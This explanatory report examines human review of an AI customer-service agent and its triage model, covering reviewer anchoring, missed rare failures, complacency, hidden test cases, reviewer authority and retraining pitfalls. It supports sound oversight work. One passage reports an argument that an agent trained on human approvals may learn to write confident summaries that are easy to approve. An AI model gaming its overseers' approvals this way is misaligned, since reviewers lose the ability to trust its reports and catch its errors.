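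Combining a person's judgement with an AI's can work very well under the right conditions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people in a question-answering contest guessed first and then saw answers from AI teammates. Their teams were right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time for always picking the better AI answer and slightly more than a third for people alone.

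### A screen for one disputed refund

For the toaster case, the shop could build a screen with four steps:

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The full transcript, the action log (posted day 28, arrived day 33, refund refused) and the returns policy in force that day | Reads it, and opens earlier contacts if necessary |
| First verdict | The questions in the shop's standard | Answers them, marks the severity and selects the policy clause that decides the case |
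| The AI's view | The triage model's answers, with the sentence and clause behind each one | Checks any answer that differs |
| Final verdict | Both sets of answers | Keeps or changes the first verdict and gives a short reason |

The first step should contain no risk score, warning colour or AI summary, but software can still help by finding the right documents. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that point content moderators to the relevant policy clauses, so they don't have to search a long rulebook. However, the choice of clause can decide the verdict. If the screen showed only "returns within 30 days" and left out the next sentence, about posting, the reviewer would probably make the same mistake as the AI. The shop should show the whole section on returns and let the reviewer find the relevant sentence.

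After selecting that clause, the reviewer can record that the refusal was wrong before seeing the triage model's conflicting answer. That answer cites the arrival date, which the reviewer can check against the clause in a few seconds. In another case, the model might be right. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what people's sentences reveal about them, showed annotators a model's output only after they had made their own judgement. The output included some things they had missed, such as "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

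The software should save both verdicts. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard experiment for measuring reliance, in which people give an answer, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. The shop would be collecting the same data in its daily work. Suppose reviewers change their verdict in 30 cases for which the shop later settles the correct answer. If 20 changes corrected a mistake and ten introduced one, the third step is helping. If the numbers are reversed, the shop should remove it. The shop should repeat this check every few months because practice can change the result.

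When reviewers label the random sample that the shop uses to measure its triage model, they shouldn't see the AI's view at all. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that people anchor on AI suggestions, which brings their labels closer to the AI's and can distort any test of the AI against those labels. If reviewers copied the triage model's mistakes, the shop would count those mistakes as correct.

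### The cost in time

AI assistance doesn't necessarily make reviewing faster. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, trained tutors took about 6.7 seconds per message without AI, 5.9 seconds with only the AI's verdict and 10.3 seconds when it also gave reasons. The reasons didn't significantly improve accuracy. In the DeepMind experiments, every form of assistance made raters slower, and those who saw search results and quotes completed about 15 sentences an hour.

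The shop's reviewers already have to record a verdict, so the new screen adds time mainly after that. If checking the AI's view takes two minutes, doing so for all 3,870 monthly flags would add 129 hours to the 516 hours of reviewing, an increase of a quarter. The shop could show the AI's view only when it differs from the reviewer's. If that happened in one case in five, the extra work would be about 26 hours a month.

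Reviewers may also dislike the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. The shop could start by using the step for disputed refunds and other cases that may be serious, and keep a simpler screen for minor complaints about tone.

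Customer service research lacks direct evidence on whether reviewers make better decisions after seeing an AI's verdict. Researchers have mostly compared AI and human judgements made separately, which can test the AI's accuracy but not its effect on reviewers. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, for example, people and a language model rated customers' feelings in 500 Alibaba chats and agreed 87 percent of the time.

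The closest test in a live review queue comes from content moderation and gives some support for showing reviewers the AI's verdict. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) reports a pilot at Google in which moderators saw a model's verdict with keywords explaining it. The share of harmful items they caught rose by 9 percentage points and their precision rose by 11, with no significant change in reviewing time. An average gain can hide over-reliance if the model is usually right, as the DeepMind results for reasoning and verdicts show. Even so, a shop whose reviewers miss many failures that its AI catches might do better by showing them the verdict from the start.

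The shop could settle the question by randomly assigning conversations with known answers to the two screens. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 90 percent in the share of failures that reviewers recognise, it would need about 200 verdicts per screen on conversations that contain a failure. It should also include conversations without a failure, and compare the screens separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong.

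## How reviewers fail at volume, and how to detect it

Suppose the shop's reviewers recognise 80 percent of the serious failures they read. The triage model flags 90 percent of the month's 1,000 failures, so the combined sensitivity of the model and the reviewers is:

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

Together, the triage model and the reviewers catch 720 failures. Another 100 never reach a reviewer, and reviewers pass 180 as sound. Raising the triage model's sensitivity to 95 percent would catch 40 more failures, but raising the reviewers' to 90 percent would catch 90 more.

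Reviewers miss failures for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix another. Much of the best evidence comes from people searching images for tumours, weapons or letters of the alphabet, so it applies to reading conversations only by analogy.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a rare target more often than a common one, even when it is no harder to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with artificial images of luggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate quadrupled.

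Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3 percent to only about 1 percent. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a laboratory.

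| | Normal work (about 1 percent with cancer) | Laboratory (50 percent with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30 percent | 12 percent |
| Healthy scans reported as abnormal | 20 percent | 27 percent |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers at work. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but rarity had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from everything else. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a sign of publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller than the pooled estimate.

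Greater caution doesn't fully explain the radiologists' results. The standard model of these decisions measures how well people tell the two kinds of case apart like this:

discrimination = z(share of targets reported) − z(share of non-targets reported)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. By this measure, the radiologists scored 1.79 in the laboratory and 1.37 at work. At work, their false alarm rate was 20 percent, down from 27 percent in the laboratory, and they missed 30 percent of cancers. If they had only become more reluctant to report cancer, they would have missed about 17 percent. Interruptions or tiredness might explain the additional misses, although 50 cancers and 50 healthy scans are too few to be sure.

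Some studies find less of a problem with rare targets. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for them, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses, which people correct if they get the chance. A button that reopens the last case would give reviewers that chance and cost the shop almost nothing.

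About 23 percent of the shop's flagged conversations contain a serious failure, so reviewers aren't especially vulnerable to the low-prevalence effect there. They are more vulnerable when reviewing the random sample of unflagged conversations, where only about one in 960 contains a failure. As the AI agent improves, failures will become rare in the flagged queue too.

Misses in the random sample make the triage model look better than it is. Suppose the model flags 900 of 1,000 failures, and reviewers recognise 80 percent of the flagged failures but only 60 percent of those in the sample. On average, the shop would then estimate 720 flagged failures and 60 unflagged ones, a total of 780. It would calculate that the model catches 92 percent of failures, when it actually catches 90 percent.

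False alarms can do even more damage. If reviewers wrongly fail 0.5 percent of the sound conversations in a sample of 961, they will add about five false failures. Each counts as 100 in the weighted estimate, so the shop would overestimate its failures by almost 500. A second reviewer should therefore check every failure found in this sample.

Mixing the sample into the flagged queue, without telling reviewers which conversations are which, would raise the share of failures among the conversations they see to about 19 percent. This may still not help them catch rare kinds of failure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Reviewers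 who see wrong refunds every day could similarly overlook a leaked address.

### Losing concentration

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for missed targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, giving reviewers breaks or more varied work will help more than encouraging them to report more doubtful cases.

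Even a capable person can fail at oversight when the work is dull. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person can't help drifting off, the supervision will eventually fail, whatever that person's training or intentions.

It is hard to say how long a reviewer can work before this happens. The half-hour limit that Scult and colleagues cite applies to watching for rare events, whereas a reviewer opens each case, looks things up and records an answer. Evans and colleagues' laboratory session lasted about three hours, and the radiologists missed only 12 percent of cancers, though the cancers were frequent, which may have helped keep them alert.

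The shop could measure the decline directly by comparing the share of known failures reviewers catch early and late in a shift. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 85 to 75 percent, it would need about 250 known failures in each period. A small team would have to collect these over many months.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

Complacency means checking a system less because it rarely seems to go wrong. It differs slightly from over-reliance on a displayed verdict, because a complacent reviewer may never look closely enough to form their own view. The concern comes partly from aviation and other automated work, where operators mostly watch a machine do the job properly.

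PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent without any edits. Yet 90 percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

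Rarity can't explain much of this, because 22 percent of the drafts were faulty, about the same as the share of failures among the shop's flags. But the physicians were answering patients, while the shop's reviewers read a conversation specifically to find out whether it went wrong. The shop's reviewers should therefore do better, but this needs to be tested.

Clinicians do reject some bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI system to look for errors in 1,570 drafts. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among the 1,438 they didn't. A few subtle errors, such as failing to recommend urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The largest difference was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts, so this is weak evidence that clinicians are more likely to miss subtle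 errors.

### Standards that move

A reviewer's standard can change over several months even when they pay close attention. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, was 0.92 in the first main batch but only 0.60 in the seventh.

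Two of the students also gave longer runs of the same label as the work went on, which may mean they were labelling without much thought. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches coincided with university deadlines and took longer to finish, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from that of workload. The students may also have reached 0.98 by, for example, sitting together and discussing the tweets, although the study's instructions called for independent work.

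Reviewers could become stricter as the AI agent improves. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. When one category became rare and people got no feedback on their answers, they began to put items in it that they had previously left out. If wrong refunds became rare at the shop, reviewers might start to fail replies that were merely curt. The reported failure rate would then stay level while the AI agent improved.

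Telling reviewers the correct answer after every case may make them less likely to flag rare problems. Across the visual-search studies, immediate feedback made people even less willing to report rare targets, probably because it kept reminding them that most cases contained nothing. Summaries after a block of cases had no clear effect, though that finding rests on six estimates from one publication. The shop could give reviewers a weekly summary and check whether their accuracy changes.

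Sometimes the written standard changes too often for reviewers to apply it. In a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, a worker says that raters' guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently. To check whether its reviewers' standards have changed, the shop can have them judge the same set of old conversations every few months, with the policy that applied to those conversations on the screen. If the failure rate on that set rises from 20 to 30 percent, the AI agent can't have caused the increase.

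### Fluent wording and hurried judgement

An AI agent can state the wrong returns policy as smoothly as the right one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an AI answer was accurate. But people can also be too suspicious. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites experiments in which labelling a text as AI-generated made people think it less accurate, whether or not it was true.

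Neither result settles how wording affects a reviewer who has the policy open. The shop could test this by writing a confident and a hesitant version of a conversation, both with the same wrong statement about postage, and randomly assigning each reviewer one of them. If reviewers caught the error more often in the hesitant version, they would be responding to tone as well as to the policy.

Haste can also make a serious problem look minor. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a physician co-author checked AI-written clinical notes, reviewing 70 items in one 58-minute sitting. In a quick pass without the AI's severity grades, the physician rated one of ten missing facts as critical. On a second look that was no longer blind, the physician rated six as critical. About half of the change came from context the physician had not considered in the quick pass. Seeing the earlier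 grades may also have influenced the physician, and the result comes from only one reviewer.

### People who grade AI text for pay

Studies with human graders show how long careful reading takes. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories and took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, with individual medians from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 people each judged about 90 pieces of writing feedback and took a median of 82 seconds per piece. Participants in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* were advised to spend 20 to 30 minutes on 20 labels and two hidden check questions, but took 35 minutes on average.

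Paying people and screening them doesn't guarantee careful work. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowdworkers to check AI summaries, after running several pilots and offering a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24 percent of the workers passed the check, though it was designed to be simple and visible. Two AI models passed it. The paper concludes that crowdworkers aren't suitable for tasks that involve long texts and potentially subjective judgements, as reviewing customer conversations often does. Trained employees who know the shop's policies should do better, but they can also skim.

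Some paid workers use AI to do their tasks for them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of this, such as copying and pasting, among 250 people who answered surveys in the summer of 2025. Suspected AI use ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific, a research platform, to over 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers an AI had written. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites another study in which 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

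These figures concern written answers, so they don't show how often paid graders let an AI choose a rating. At least one report does cover AI training work. Futurism describes internal documents in which Scale AI, a data company, complained that contractors helping to train Google's AI had submitted "GPT-generated thought processes".

If a reviewer at the shop did this, the company would record a second AI opinion as a human verdict. Ordinary attention checks wouldn't reveal it, because AI models can pass them. A clear rule against using AI may help. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

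### Do AI agents push people out of oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems reinforce one another. An AI agent takes more steps than a person can follow, so the person gets used to approving them without much thought. Because the person does less of the work, their skills decline and they become less able to notice mistakes. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

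It is a position paper with no new experiment, and the evidence is stronger for some steps in its argument than for others. The experiment with physicians supports the claim that putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee effective review. The claim that overseeing AI erodes people's skills has weaker support, because much of the evidence comes from people, such as programmers and essay writers, who use AI to do their own work rather than oversee it. The training loop is plausible, and the paper presents it as a potential risk.

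Some evidence also suggests that decline is not inevitable. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators successfully caught automated systems' errors. Google DeepMind's fact-checking raters became more accurate without AI help as they practised, although some of the improvement may reflect who stayed in the study. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt, replying that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act and then moves on.

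Their argument therefore seems to apply most to someone who approves an agent's actions all day, and less to a reviewer who checks finished conversations against a policy and keeps using the relevant skills. The shop could test it by randomly assigning reviewers to screens that either show the AI's view or never do, and comparing the two groups' unaided accuracy when they start and again after six months.

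### Hidden known cases

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's accuracy is to put conversations with settled verdicts into the normal queue. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at airports, called Threat Image Projection. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard need further training.

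Hidden cases may also help people catch real targets. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the ordinary images. Students found more of those Ts when the researchers added 50 images and gave feedback on each added image. The extra images came either in one block, with a T in half of them, or spread through the task, with a T in every one. False alarms stayed rare. But when students had to look for both T and O, the benefit went mainly to whichever letter the researchers had planted more often, so planting wrong refunds probably won't help reviewers notice leaked addresses.

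Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in earlier experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only remedy that improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen.

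The shop should test reviewers on both serious failures and sound conversations that its triage model flagged by mistake. If the test contained only failures, a reviewer who failed every conversation would get a perfect score. The test should also include failures that the triage model missed, because a reviewer who secretly relied on an AI might pass a test made only of cases that are easy for AI.

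The results can still mislead:

- Old product names or missing order records may give the test cases away.
- Cases taken from complaints may be easier than the failures reviewers usually miss.
- A small test says little about one person. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 failures, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. Measuring it to within five points takes about 250 failures.

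The software must also stop verdicts on test cases from causing real refunds or entering the failure statistics. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists learned that a scan was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. The shop could do the same, and should tell its reviewers in advance that the queue contains test cases.

### Blind second review

Hidden cases come from the past, so the shop also needs to check verdicts on new conversations. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the 900 flagged failures and never fail a sound conversation, they will pass 3,150 flagged conversations, including the 180 failures they missed. A second reviewer, without seeing the first verdict, could read a random 315 of the passed conversations in 42 hours. That sample would contain about 18 failures, and the second reviewer would find about 14 of them if they also caught 80 percent.

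Scaling this up gives an estimate of about 140 missed failures when there are really 180. The estimate would be even lower if both reviewers tended to miss the same cases. Evans and colleagues' results suggest that a second reader can recover many misses, since all six laboratory readers found almost half of the cancers missed at work. The physicians' results are less promising, because if each physician independently misses two-thirds of faulty drafts, two of them will both miss about 44 percent.

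Two reviewers who both skim will agree on most conversations, so high agreement is reassuring only if they also do well on cases where the right decision is already known. The second reviewer should come from outside the first reviewer's immediate team where possible, and neither should know which conversations will get a second reading.

### Overturn rates and time

The overturn rate is the share of the triage model's flags that reviewers reject. It costs nothing to collect, but is easy to misread. Suppose four reviewers each get 100 flagged conversations, 23 of which contain a serious failure:

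| Reviewer | Flags rejected | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every case correctly | 77 | 0 |
| Misses about one failure in five | 82 | 5 |
| Accepts every flag | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects every flag | 100 | 23 |

The difference between 77 and 82 could be due to chance, so this measure can't distinguish the first two reviewers. It does identify the reviewer who accepts everything, but only because the example specifies how many flags are correct. In practice, the shop learns its triage model's precision from its reviewers. If they all accepted every flag, the shop would calculate a precision of 100 percent and conclude the model was excellent.

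A low overturn rate can also be correct. Suppose a rule flags refunds that the AI agent promised but never paid, and 95 percent of its flags are right. A careful reviewer would reject only 5 percent of the flags, and about 13 percent of the time would reject none in a batch of 40. Adding known false flags to the queue would show whether the reviewer was accepting only correct flags or accepting everything.

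Mitchell and colleagues suggest reading these rates alongside the time reviewers spend on each case. If reviewers get faster while their approval rate stays the same, or spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, they may have stopped checking. Teams can also use logs to see whether reviewers opened the policy and the order record.

Time alone is a poor guide to quality. The students who labelled tweets sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but their agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* kept the ratings of an unusually fast annotator, a professional reader. Removing that person's ratings changed the results about as much as removing those of some of the slowest annotators.

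The shop should use short reading times to choose which reviewers to check, then look at their results on cases where the right decision is already known. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the shop tracks reading time can leave a conversation open without reading it.

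### Limits on load

If the shop gives reviewers more cases than they can read properly, catching those who skim won't solve the problem. Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each needs, and C is the time available. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some items or read them less thoroughly.

Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the time examiners get for each application. After these promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. Patent examination resembles conversation review more than searching for letters on a screen does, because examiners and conversation reviewers both compare documents with a written standard.

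Hiring more reviewers only delays an overload if the workload keeps growing. In Naito's model, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by only 2.6 years if the load grows by 30 percent a year. The model is theoretical and concerns institutions that anyone can send work to. A shop has more control because it can give conversations to its AI agent more slowly.

At eight minutes per case, a reviewer could review about 52 cases in seven hours without a break. With a limit of 40 a day per person, the shop would need between four and five reviewers for its 3,870 flags, instead of a little over three. Without enough staff, the limit would only lengthen the queue. If 40 became a target, reviewers might also rush through hard cases to finish on time.

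Rotation can also give reviewers a break from repetitive work and help them keep other skills. But if a strict reviewer replaces a lenient one, the failure rate will rise even though the AI agent hasn't changed. Assigning cases at random among everyone on duty and giving each person the same known cases makes this easier to detect.

### Distressing conversations

Some customers write about suicide, violence or abuse, and a triage model concentrates these conversations in the reviewers' queue. Suppose 200 of the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations contain such material. A reviewer who read 40 random conversations a day would see one about every 12 working days. If the triage model flagged all 200, the same reviewer would see about two a day.

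Content moderation shows how seriously review work can affect the people who do it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that reviewing disturbing posts had harmed their mental health. Tangermann, in *AI Grunt Work*, relays a Guardian report that people who rate AI answers for Google also often encounter extremely disturbing content. Text conversations may be less shocking than videos of violence, so reviewing them may do less harm than moderation, but reviewers may also read a distressed person's words at length.

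Sending all 200 conversations to one trained specialist would give that person about ten every working day. Spreading them across the team would reduce each person's exposure but expose more people, some with less training. A small, rotating group of volunteers is probably a better compromise. They should know what a case contains before they open it, be able to pass it on without explaining why, and have access to counselling in working hours. The shop shouldn't count these cases towards anyone's daily target or reuse them as routine hidden tests.

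## Giving the reviewer's decision effect

A reviewer can catch a failure and record it correctly without anything changing for the customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. The employee said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused to pay him the difference between the full and reduced fares.

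Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. It rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that a customer doesn't have to check the chatbot's answers against another page.

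The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to the woman who paid postage on her cracked kettle. An employee with the authority to pay Moffatt could have ended the dispute a year earlier.

### Authority to change the outcome

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can reduce the risks of an AI system only if they have enough power over the outcome, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions, and want to prevent the harm. For example, the AI agent refused the customer's toaster refund because her parcel arrived on day 33, although she had posted it on day 28. The reviewer needs access to the posting date, time to look it up, and enough knowledge of the returns policy to see why it matters. They also need the power to reverse the refusal and pay her 90 dollars.

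Companies can easily give reviewers controls that have no effect. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where people ignore the overseer's actions by default. A "disagree" button that sends a message to an inbox nobody reads would be another example.

A good test of the reviewer's authority is what happens if nobody responds to their verdict. If the AI agent's refusal stands until a manager confirms the verdict, it stands in every case the manager doesn't get to, even if the reviewer decided to pay. The shop could let reviewers pay up to 200 dollars immediately. For larger sums, the reviewer's verdict could take effect after two working days unless a named manager overrules it and writes down why.

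A reviewer whose bonus shrinks with every refund has an incentive to uphold refusals. And a reviewer who can't change the outcome can't fairly be blamed for it, even if their name is on the record. Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control together make someone morally responsible.

### What follows from one verdict

If the reviewer decides that the toaster refusal was wrong, the shop should refund the 90 dollars straight away and tell the customer that its earlier answer was mistaken. She shouldn't have to apply again or prove the posting date, since the shop already has it.

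Next, the shop has to find everyone else with the same problem, which is easy here because the AI agent logs its refusals. Say the log contains 240 refusals for lateness over the past seven weeks, and in 80 of them the customer had posted the parcel within 30 days. The shop owes all 80 customers a refund, whether or not they objected.

The kettle error is harder to trace because the AI agent gave advice but took no action. Someone has to search the transcripts for mentions of damaged goods and return postage. Suppose the search finds 450 likely cases, 400 of them real, and the postage was 6 dollars each. Reviewing a case takes eight minutes and costs 4 dollars, so reviewing all 450 would cost 1,800 dollars. Refunding the postage to everyone without a review would waste only 300 dollars on the 50 customers who weren't owed anything, so the shop should do that. But some customers probably kept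 their broken goods because they didn't want to pay the postage. They lost far more than 6 dollars, and the shop should offer them a free return.

Then somebody has to work out why the AI agent went wrong. If the policy's wording is ambiguous, the shop should rewrite it. If the order system gives the AI agent only the arrival date, new wording won't help, because the agent also needs the date the customer posted the parcel. Until the problem is fixed, staff should decide every late return.

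The shop can test the repair by replaying all 240 conversations up to the point of refusal. The repaired agent should grant the 80 refunds that were wrongly refused and still refuse the other 160. If the shop tested only those 80, an agent that refunded everybody would pass.

Finally, the shop should keep a record that somebody else could use:

| Entry | Toaster case |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Wrong refusal, serious because the shop owed the customer money |
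| Deciding clause | The 30 days run until posting |
| Triage model's view | Refusal probably correct |
| Cause | The order system gave the AI agent only the arrival date |
| Remedy | 90 dollars refunded and error explained |
| Others affected | 80 customers, counting this one |
| Repair | Posting date added, 240 conversations replayed |

If the same cause turns up again after the date of the repair, the repair didn't work. A record that contained only "refund issued" wouldn't reveal this.

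### The retraining trap

The reviewers' verdicts can also help to improve the triage model, most obviously as training data. But if reviewers judge only flagged conversations, that data will not include the failures the model missed.

The shop's triage model misses 100 serious failures in a typical month. Suppose 60 of them involve wrong return deadlines, which the model scores close to zero and so never flags. The training data will contain hundreds of wrong refunds but no wrong deadlines. If the retrained model gets better at spotting wrong refunds, its precision will rise and the shop will think the model has improved. If wrong deadlines then double to 120 a month, the flagged queue won't show the increase.

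Two common shortcuts make this worse. One is labeling every unflagged conversation as sound, which gives the model all 100 missed failures as examples of good service. The other is accepting every reviewer's verdict as correct. The 180 flagged failures that reviewers miss each month then enter the training data as sound conversations, and the model learns to stop flagging similar cases.

The random sample that the shop already uses to estimate its missed failures can also reveal the wrong deadlines. If the shop samples 1 percent of unflagged conversations each month, the first month's sample has a 45 percent chance of including at least one of the 60 wrong deadlines, and the chance rises to 84 percent over three months. If reviewers recognise only 60 percent of the failures in the sample, the chance of finding one within three months drops to 66 percent.

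One example is too little to train on, but the shop can use it to find more. Somebody can search the unflagged conversations for other statements about deadlines, have reviewers judge them, and add the results to the training data. The shop shouldn't include these conversations in its estimate of the failure rate, because it didn't find them at random. It should also keep part of each random sample out of training, so that it doesn't test the model on conversations used to train it.

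Random sampling reduces the problem without removing it. A very rare kind of failure can stay out of the sample for years. Even when the sample includes such a failure, reviewers will label it as sound if their misreading of the policy matches the triage model's error.

### Appeals and hard cases

Customers can sometimes correct a mistake that both the AI and the reviewer made, if they know the decision, the reason for it and how to challenge it. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* describes a basic appeals process for users whose accounts or content OpenAI has acted against. OpenAI may tell them why it acted, and they can appeal by email or through its support service. It may reconsider in light of new information, and it reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. The word "may" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, so the shop could go further and promise reasons and a reply by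 a fixed date.

Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal, and they should read the evidence before the earlier verdicts. If the appeal succeeds, the shop should treat the case like any other confirmed failure and look for more customers with the same problem. Appeals can't replace audits, though. The kettle customer believed the wrong answer, so she had no reason to appeal.

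Reviewers also need somewhere to send cases they can't settle. A case about a dented kettle can go to whoever owns the returns policy, and a possible leak of personal data can go to a privacy specialist. The reviewer should say what they would decide and why they are unsure. Whoever takes the case should tell the reviewer the outcome so that the reviewer can handle the next similar case.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer review process for violent threats. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police. The company published this in April 2026, two months after a mass shooting in Canada made its earlier decisions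 publicly controversial.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* reported that OpenAI had banned the suspected attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police. Authorities said the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself.

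In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirms that an automated system detected the account and that people then reviewed it. They considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but concluded that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

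The triage therefore put the right account in front of a person, but what happened next is disputed. Owen and Hayes (2026) write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI employees debated whether to go to the police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people who were at the school have sued, alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the head of that team was involved in the decision or that public relations played any part.

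More accurate triage would not have fixed the problem in this case under either side's account. The threshold was too strict for this case if OpenAI's account is right, whereas the plaintiffs' account implies that the investigators made the correct decision but lacked the authority to carry it out.

British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI, and asserts that a single call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). That may be true, but it is hard to judge the threshold for calling the police from one outcome. We would also need to know how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 and came to nothing. If there were 1,000 of them, a threshold low enough to catch this account might also have sent the police to 1,000 people who were never going to hurt anyone. Some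 people would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't, and measuring the triage system's accuracy can't resolve that disagreement.

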